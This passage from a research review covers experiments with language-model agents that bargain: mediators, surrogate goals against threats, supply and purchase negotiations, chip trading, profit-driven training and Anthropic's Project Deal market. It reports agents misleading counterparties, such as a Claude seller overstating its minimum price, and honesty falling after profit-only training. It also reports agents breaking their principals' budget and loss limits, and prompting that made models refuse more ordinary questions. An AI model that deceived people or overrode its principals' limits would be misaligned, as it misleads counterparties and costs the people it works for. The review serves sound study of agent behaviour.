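Under contracts, however, Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. GPT-4o had more to gain from protection because, with no mechanism, it often cooperated with models that defected and averaged −0.13.

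All six models averaged above 0 with mediators and with contracts, so none did worse overall than under mutual defection. These averages don't rule out losses in individual matches. The models designed the mediators themselves, so the mediators had no built-in rule against loss. The experiment therefore tests whether voluntary arrangements help language models cooperate, rather than whether a guarantee like the Pareto Mediator's protects each of them.

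### Surrogate goals

A mediator can't protect an agent from a rival that refuses mediation and makes threats instead. Tobias Baumann proposed a different protection in 2017. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), a republished summary of his idea, he suggests giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal. He hoped that anyone who wanted to threaten the agent would target this goal instead of something that matters.

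*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants and at the same cost if she follows through. If the agent refuses and she burns the $100, Bob loses nothing.

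Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage, and his agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time. Without a surrogate goal, Bob expects to lose $580: $180 from giving in and $400 from the advertisements. With one, he expects to lose only the $180, because the surrogate goal protects him from the damage of threats that are carried out. It does not protect him from extortion, so he is still worse off than if Alice had never threatened him.

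The agent has to respond to both kinds of threat the same way. If it gives in to threats to burn money only 20% of the time, Alice will do better by threatening to run advertisements. If it gives in to them 90% of the time, Bob's expected loss rises to $270. Even if the agent responds identically to both threats, Alice is only indifferent between them. Bob could give her a reason to prefer burning money by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, that change could make his agent refuse when it should have given in.

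### Four ways to build one

Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving a language model this goal:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals, tell the model to treat money-burning threats like ordinary ones, and give examples of each kind.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a money-burning threat as it would have answered the matching ordinary threat.
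- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a text contains a money-burning threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version. A program runs each step in a separate conversation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but a model fine-tuned for the task does the rewriting.

A model that can identify a threat as a surrogate may also infer that its user is in no real danger, and refuse to give in. The three-step method therefore uses separate conversations, so that the model making the decision sees only an ordinary threat.

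The models were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. All were at least two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5.

The tests of these methods used 101 scenarios that GPT-4 wrote and people checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

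By default, some models were inclined never to give in to threats, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. Before the test, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote long instructions, with examples, to get the models to give in to serious threats and ignore pointless ones. As a result, the behaviour that the surrogate goals had to reproduce came partly from those instructions.

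### How well the methods worked

For each scenario, let p be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and q the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The measure of success is the average of (q − p)² across scenarios, and closer to 0 is better. Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 20 answers per scenario and corrected for sampling error, so estimates of this measure can be slightly below 0.

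Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind. Prompting did much worse, and this ranking held across the models. The trained translator also did better than prompting. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

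Oesterheld and colleagues note that an average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. The same average could also mean that the model matches perfectly in 100 scenarios and is off by 32 points in one other. A rival that knew about the exception could exploit it. The measure also treats giving in too often and too rarely as equally bad, although the two errors affect Bob differently.

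A surrogate goal shouldn't change anything else the agent does. For example, an agent that tried to prevent any burning of money might waste its owner's resources. To check for this, Oesterheld and colleagues had GPT-4 generate further scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as an accidental fire or an art performance. They also used GPT-4 to filter out unsuitable scenarios, which left 1,216.

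| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, immediate answer | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10 percentage points |
| Prompting, with reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

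Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting had less predictable effects. It made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more questions. GPT-4 did as well as before, but became far more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with various statements about goals and values.

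Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is the best overall. It has an advantage because a model that detects no surrogate threat handles the text exactly as it did before. Prompting might do better with current models, but these results can't establish that.

### Whether a rival would cooperate

The threats in this experiment were fixed texts, with no player in Alice's role, and the model could only give in or refuse. The results show that developers can make a language model treat two written threats almost alike, but not that a rival would choose the harmless one.

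Alice first has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burning money. A good average over 101 scenarios might persuade her if she knew Bob was running the system she had tested. But with the three-step method, Bob could switch off the detection step without retraining the model, and his agent could then ignore her. She would need to inspect the system he is using, or see a record of how it had responded to others.

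Alice must also find threatening to burn money as attractive as threatening to run the advertisements. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information about how attractive she finds each threat as a key obstacle. Suppose Alice owns an advertising company and can run a $100 campaign for $40. Burning $100 would cost her more than running the campaign, so she'll threaten to run the advertisements unless Bob's agent also responds to a threat to burn $40. Bob may not know her costs, and if he asks, she has a reason to misstate them.

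Alice may also threaten the agent's surrogate goal and its real goals at once. In the original Center on Long-Term Risk post, Baumann advises choosing a surrogate goal unrelated to the real goals, so that a single act can't harm both. For example, if the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat against the owner would target both that goal and the owner's life. But he adds that someone who wants to make the largest possible threat might target both goals even if they are unrelated.

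Real disputes also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. Bob might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent by using each kind of threat, which avoids having to define a matching response.

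## Experiments with language-model agents that bargain

The agents in most bargaining experiments have no mediator and no surrogate goal. Their only protection against a bad deal is usually an instruction in the prompt to refuse it. Because researchers invent the deals, they know exactly what each one is worth to each side.

A bargain can go badly in three ways. Suppose a good costs the seller $40 and is worth $90 to the buyer, so a trade would create a gain of $50. If they trade at $45, the seller gets only $5 of that gain but is still better off than with no deal. If they argue until the buyer gives up, the $50 gain is lost. If they trade at $35, the seller loses $5, and this is the only one of the three outcomes that leaves anyone worse off than with no deal.

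### A supply contract with hidden demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over an invented supply contract. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

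Liang and Xu tested three models from each of three companies. The flagships, all from the second half of 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The others were three mid-tier models and three older "baseline" models, including GPT-4o-mini from 2024.

In 2,160 of the negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself under the standard rules. The copies agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus, the most that a contract could earn the two sides together. Poorly chosen contract terms accounted for most of the missing 4.6 percentage points, failures to agree for 1.1, and loss-making contracts for 0.6.

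The agents were slow, however, taking 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal players in a game-theoretic benchmark. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor that shrinks later profits. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 counts as 90 if the deal comes in the second round and 81 in the third. By this measure, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors.

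Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. In the benchmark, a seller that moves first proposes a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts at once. A low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, and the two settle in the second round. The language models opened at about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither type of buyer.

How much this delay matters in practice depends on how much value is lost with each round. Two programs can exchange three rounds of offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of what a firm would lose. The discount is more realistic if a person has to approve each offer. Discounting also changes which model looks best. Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after, because it took 3.75 rounds. The older Gemini-2.5-Flash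 also achieved 98.7%, but it took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

### Contracts that lose money

In 138 of the self-play negotiations (about 6.5% of those that ended in a deal), one side accepted a contract with a negative expected profit. Its prompt had instructed it to refuse such contracts, and refusing was worth 0.

Nearly all of these contracts involved a baseline model. The rate was 19.2% for the baseline models, 0.6% for the mid-tier models and zero for the flagships. Among the three baseline models, it was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

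Buyers accounted for 109 of the 138 losses, probably because they had the harder calculation. A seller that supplies 40 units only has to check that the payment covers its cost of 1,200. A low-demand buyer that orders 40 units will sell only about 36 on average, because demand falls short of 40 half the time and the buyer can't sell more than 40 when demand is higher. Its expected revenue is about 2,160. A buyer that assumes it will sell everything expects 2,400, so it may agree to pay 2,300 and lose about 140 on average.

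GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only two models that couldn't reason step by step before answering. They were also among the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Even when Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of both sides' expected profits, which would enforce individual rationality, at least for the values in the prompt.

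Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar failures in consumer purchases. They had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, haggle over vehicles, electronics and real estate. The products and retail prices were real, but GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets and some sellers' agents sold below cost, although the prompts forbade both.

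The tests included cases in which no good deal existed. Suppose a laptop costs the seller $700 and the buyer's budget is $560, or 80% of the seller's cost. Any sale would break at least one side's limit, so both agents should walk away.

Buyers' agents also sometimes offered more than the retail price. An agent with a budget of 120% of retail could do this without breaking any rule. Whether the offer would be a true loss depends on the default point. If the buyer could have bought the same laptop in a shop, the default was a purchase at the shop's price, and an agent that checks only its budget is using the wrong limit. Agents with high budgets gave in more readily and got smaller discounts on the same products.

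### Why the patience setting mattered so much

In the supply-contract experiment, both agents knew both discount factors. An agent with a factor of 0.4 values a profit of 100 in the next round at 40 now. If it expects to get 100 by waiting, it should accept anything above 40 immediately, while an agent with a factor of 0.9 should reject anything below 90. A patient agent can therefore offer an impatient one very little and still expect it to accept.

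| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Buyer's share among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The models' deals favoured the patient side, as theory predicts, but stayed much closer to an equal split.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, which is about 14% of all the variation. The four factors in their calculation (patience, model tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer) together explain only about 15%. The calculation leaves out which company made the model, although average shares differed by as much as 30 points between companies. Patience stood out partly because Liang and Xu varied it widely and wrote it into the formula for each agent's payoff.

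A firm can put any discount factor in a prompt, even one that doesn't match its actual loss from delay. For sellers with a true factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when the prompt gave 0.9. This works because the other agent treats the stated number as true, much as a bargaining rule does when a party misreports its utility function.

When the true factor was 0.9, the highest setting tested, every model did best as a seller with a setting that matched it. But five of the nine did better as buyers when the prompt made them less patient than their principal, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 on average from a setting of 0.7. Liang and Xu held the other side's setting fixed, so they didn't test what happens when both firms choose their settings strategically.

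### Trading chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people. They recruited 216 participants and put them in groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, both gain when the first gives it to the second for a green chip. Each player made three proposals, and participants could keep their gains from one game in cash.

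Qian and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents (both May 2024 versions) and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values. It proposes the trade that best combines likely acceptance with gain for itself, then rules out any values that the replies contradict.

The benchmark was the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of it, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 42% to 45%. These groups wasted far more value than the agents in the supply-contract study, but they had a harder task, with three players and only nine proposals to find the right swaps.

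People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but bargained very differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left the proposer worse off. Other language models readily accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused.

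Accepting an offer too early can also mean missing a better one. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. The next proposal was ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

The payout rule counted any final loss as zero, so the reported payouts don't show how much players lost. People, language models and Bayesian agents also played only in separate groups. GPT-4o's generosity barely reduced its group's total gains, because another copy of GPT-4o received what it gave away. Against the Bayesian agents, the same generosity could have left GPT-4o much worse off. Qian and colleagues also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

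### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to use them. For example, if a car buyer cares a lot about a luxury interior, the seller can offer one in exchange for a higher price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by having copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

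The scores run from 0, the value of walking away, to 1, the agent's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better. The agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly. But they moved their offers toward what the other side wanted without getting much in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that didn't, differing by less than $1,000 on average.

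The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either agent cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

The rules barred any contract that would leave an agent below its walk-away value. That value was very low, equal to the worst contract the agent could sign, so almost any deal was better than none and failed negotiations were a serious waste. The scores in the table appear to cover only completed deals. If failures count as 0, the two sides' combined average falls from about 0.95 when neither side is informed to about 0.87 when only the seller is.

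Information was also a disadvantage when agents bargained over price alone. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over groceries such as rice and tuna. In each round, both agents sent a message and named a price, and they traded under the same rule as in the earlier split-the-difference game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each playing against itself.

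With all five models, agents that knew only their own price limit got most of the possible gain when bargaining with agents that knew both limits, the opposite of what game theory predicts. Uninformed buyers got between 58% and 70% of the gain, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents gave way to the other side's ambitious opening offers. For example, suppose the seller's limit for a bag of rice is $1.50 and the buyer's is $2.70. An informed seller may aim for the midpoint of $2.10, while a buyer that knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 may open at $1.40 and pull the price down.

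The informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 judged their honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully open even against their own interest. A score of 2 meant withholding information without lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, mostly because of misleading claims rather than outright lies. In one negotiation, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed that its minimum price was about $1 higher than it really was.

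This dishonesty didn't get informed agents a larger share. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest model overall and earned about as much as the others. But that comparison can't show whether dishonest models do better, because each model played both buyer and seller. Anything a model gained as the seller by misleading the buyer came out of its own earnings as the buyer, so every model that closed nearly all its deals had to average about half the gain.

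More information may not hurt every model. When Erdogan and colleagues gave both agents the exact figures, GPT-6 Sol did better and Grok 4.7 did much worse.

### Whether the more capable model wins

Zhu and colleagues had every model buy from and sell to every other. o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. But o3 closed relatively few deals, so its good prices didn't make it the most profitable seller. GPT-4.1 earned the most as a seller, with 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also got better deals than smaller ones, across sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

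The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, and by 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Liang and Xu also found that the stronger model had an advantage when both came from OpenAI. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% of the surplus from a GPT-5-mini seller, but a GPT-5-mini buyer got only 35% from a GPT-5.2 seller. When the models came from different companies, the more capable one didn't reliably get more. The table shows the buyer's average share when each model bargained with itself.

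| Company | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 54% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% |

Liang and Xu's matches between flagships suggest that Qwen3-Max's 91% reflects weak selling rather than strong buying. As a seller, it kept only 27% of the surplus, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro was also the strongest buyer, with 67%. It opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to respond passively with a markup over its costs. All three flagships had achieved over 98% of the possible surplus in self-play, so a model can be good at finding a valuable contract and still let the other side take most of the value.

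The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues tested models ranging from the long-outdated GPT-3.5 to o3, a gap in ability wide enough that it likely affects most negotiations. Liang and Xu's flagship models were much closer in general ability, so habits such as how high to open may matter more. Liang and Xu contrast their result with Anthropic's Project Deal, a market in employees' own belongings where stronger agents got better prices. But those agents were all Claude models, so that result fits what Liang and Xu found when comparing OpenAI's models with each other.

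A user with a weaker model usually gets less of the gain in these matches but is still better off than without a deal. The user ends up worse off than without a deal only if the model accepts terms beyond its limit, as the baseline models often did.

### Training models to bargain

A small model can beat much larger ones if it has trained for the task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products listed on Amazon. With a budget of B, a seller's cost of C and a final price of P, the buyer's reward for a deal was

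(B − P) / |B − C|.

If the budget is $50, the cost is $30 and the price is $35, the reward is 0.75. Failing to agree earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. When the cost is above the budget, every deal gives a negative reward, so the model learns to walk away.

The model first learned to open with very low offers, and many sellers walked away. It then raised its offers until sellers agreed more often. Later it lowered them again, but by then it had learned to argue for longer and kept closing about 90% of deals. When one product was listed at $70 and the buyer's budget was $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon agreed to pay the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

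| Buyer | Seller | Deals closed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | 0.01 |
| Trained Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 92.0% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Qwen3-30B | 91.8% | 0.40 |
| Trained Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 75.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.4% | 0.18 |

Training also cut the rate of over-budget offers from 10.35% to 0.10%, which nearly eliminated an important source of true losses for the buyer. The experiment can't show whether sellers would have sold at a loss, because the software blocked any sale below cost.

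The trained buyer earned more than twice as much against the GPT-5.4 seller as a GPT-5.4 buyer did. But it failed to close a quarter of the worthwhile deals, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.4. The buyer's principal should still prefer the trained model, because the better prices more than make up for the missed deals. The seller is worse off, because it gets lower prices and closes fewer deals.

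Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured how such training affects honesty. They trained the smaller Qwen3-8B, without step-by-step reasoning, using two reinforcement-learning methods that rewarded only its own profit. Training the buyer against an untrained seller lowered the average price by about 45% of the possible gain. Training the seller against an untrained buyer raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. On the four-point scale, honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, although neither method rewarded deception directly.

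In one of the seller-training runs, the untrained buyer ended up agreeing to prices that averaged above its own limit, so it lost money on average. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give an example of a trained agent pushing past the other side's limit, in which its messages were about as bland as before training and only its offers had changed. The losing agent was a small model, though, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that a stronger one would have refused more often.

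Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. It reached a new equilibrium that favoured sellers, and it closed fewer deals than it had before training, wasting up to 14% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't make this waste unavoidable, because in these games the lowest limit a buyer could have was above the highest limit a seller could have. For a bag of rice, both sides could have accepted a fixed price of $2.10 every time.

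In the two training studies, Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to close more deals, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues' self-play agents closed fewer. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues kept the seller's behaviour fixed during training, so the buyer could learn how far to push it. In self-play, both roles become tougher at once. If firms on both sides of a market train their agents for profit, the self-play result is probably the better guide.

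### What invented goods can show

These experiments give each agent one or two partners, so an agent that makes no deal gets nothing from the negotiation. In a real market, a buyer can often go to another seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question them and place orders. The customers, restaurants and contractors were all invented.

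The best models came close to the largest possible total benefit, but only when the search system worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A customer whose agent accepts the first reasonable meal may be better off than with no meal, but worse off than if the agent had chosen another restaurant. Experiments that give an agent only one possible partner can't detect this kind of loss.

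Assigned values make true losses easy to detect. If a real seller accepts $30 for a lamp, an observer can't tell whether she was cheated or glad to be rid of it. In an experiment, the researchers know the seller's limit and can replay the negotiation with another model or a different prompt. But they lose part of this advantage when their rules block or hide losses, as the rules used by Liu, Cosentino and Qian and their colleagues did for at least one side.

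These experiments don't test whether an agent understands what its principal wants, because the prompts state the agent's budget, cost or preferences exactly. A real buyer may have no exact limit, and an agent that stays within a $560 budget can still buy the wrong laptop. Only the participants in the chip game had their own money at stake, and they traded for themselves. To find out whether agents leave their principals worse off, researchers need people who let an agent trade things they own and can judge the deals afterwards.

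## A market in which agents traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in December 2025 in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The goods included a snowboard, a broken folding bike and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Afterwards, people met to hand over what their agents had sold.

### How the market worked

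Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

The agents traded on Slack, the company's chat system. They took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they bargained in ordinary language. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents never asked for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

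Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted. Participants learned which one it was, and that the models differed, only after they had answered a survey about the deals in all four.

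Because of the random assignment, some people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and the same instructions. This makes the comparison between the models much more trustworthy than one between people who had chosen different agents. It also means that nobody handed over goods on terms Haiku agreed to. Haiku's users did worse only in simulated deals, although they didn't know the deals were simulated when they judged them.

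### What the stronger agent gained

In the market that counted, the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Each deal involved two people, so participants averaged 5.4 deals each.

The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. The estimates of same-item prices use all four markets, while the estimates of deals per person, an Opus seller's chance of a sale, and satisfaction use only the two mixed markets. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

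| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person, Opus over Haiku | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold, Opus seller | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, Opus seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, Opus buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7), Opus user | +0.22 | 0.378 |
| Chance that a listed item sold, aggressive seller | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
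| Price paid, aggressive buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The price differences were large for such cheap goods. The median item sold for $12, so an Opus agent's advantage was about a fifth of a typical price. It was much larger for some items. Haiku sold the broken bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let the buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65.

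The experiment randomised the agents but not which deals took place, so Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

When both sides have Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel. By these estimates, the same item sells for only $0.23 more than it would between two Haiku agents. Each user has a reason to want the stronger model, but any price advantage it brings is a loss to the other party and disappears once everyone has the model. Some of the two extra deals may also have been taken from other users, since a bike that an Opus agent buys is no longer available to the Haiku agents.

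A summary of Anthropic's technical appendix by the blogger dgallitelli gives average prices for each pairing in the mixed markets.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

These averages cover different items, so the $5.55 difference doesn't measure how much a Haiku buyer overpaid an Opus seller. The estimate that compares prices for the same item is less than half as large.

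### Instructions to bargain hard

About 41% of participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively, according to dgallitelli. Their items sold for roughly $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the price difference shrank to about $1 and wasn't statistically significant. Buyers who gave this instruction didn't pay less either.

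The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character while haggling over the bike.

The blogger overstates the result by calling such instructions a placebo. People chose their own instructions, so this part of the experiment wasn't randomised, and 69 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Anthropic cites a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, changing the patience figure in a prompt greatly shifted the division of the surplus. An instruction to be tough may have less effect than one that changes the terms the agent treats as acceptable.

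### Why people didn't notice

The survey asked people to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out to about 4, but these results give no sign that Haiku's users felt cheated.

This isn't very surprising, because a fair price can be well short of the best one available. An owner might consider both $38 and $65 reasonable for a broken bike, so asking whether a deal was fair is a poor way to detect a weak agent.

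Participants also ranked their four sets of deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 ranked the Haiku set higher. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few people, at least 20 would have had to rank the Opus set higher to reach the usual threshold. The result therefore doesn't rule out a real preference for the Opus deals.

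Outside an experiment, a user sees only the deal her agent made, so she has even less information to judge it by. Anthropic's worry that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off is reasonable, even though the survey is modest evidence for it. But a business that trades often could track average negotiated prices and procurement savings, as Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* suggests, and notice if one agent keeps paying slightly more.

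### Worse off than with no trade?

Zhu and colleagues had already found that stronger models get better prices in invented sales, and Project Deal extends this finding to things people own. But Project Deal's price comparisons are all between Opus and Haiku, so they don't show that Haiku's users would have done better by not trading.

Suppose the bike was worth $30 to its owner. Selling it for $38 instead of $65 leaves her $27 worse off, but still $8 better off than keeping it. But if a book is worth $13 to a buyer, and Haiku, the weaker agent, pays $14.45 where Opus would have paid $12, the buyer loses $1.45 instead of gaining $1.

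What people said after the experiment is the closest thing to a comparison with no trade. They were broadly satisfied, most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. The $100 budget may have made them easier to please. Someone whose agent spent $20 on a lamp worth $5 to her would finish with the lamp and an $80 gift card. She would be better off than before the experiment, but $15 worse off than if her agent had bought nothing.

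One purchase shows how such a loss could happen without bad bargaining. When people came to exchange their goods, one participant found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had a good idea of his taste, but either didn't know about the first snowboard or didn't take it into account.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a loss, and the new owner may have been glad to have a spare. But suppose the snowboard cost $60, and the agent valued it at $90 when a second one was worth only $20 to its owner. The agent would record a gain of $30 while the owner lost $40. The mistake is in the agent's utility function, so neither a tougher negotiator nor the Nash solution would prevent it. At any price between $20 and $90, the agent would accept a deal that leaves its owner worse off.

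An odd purchase may still be what the person asked for. The person whose agent bought the ping-pong balls for $3 had told it to choose itself a gift for under $5.

### What a friendly market leaves out

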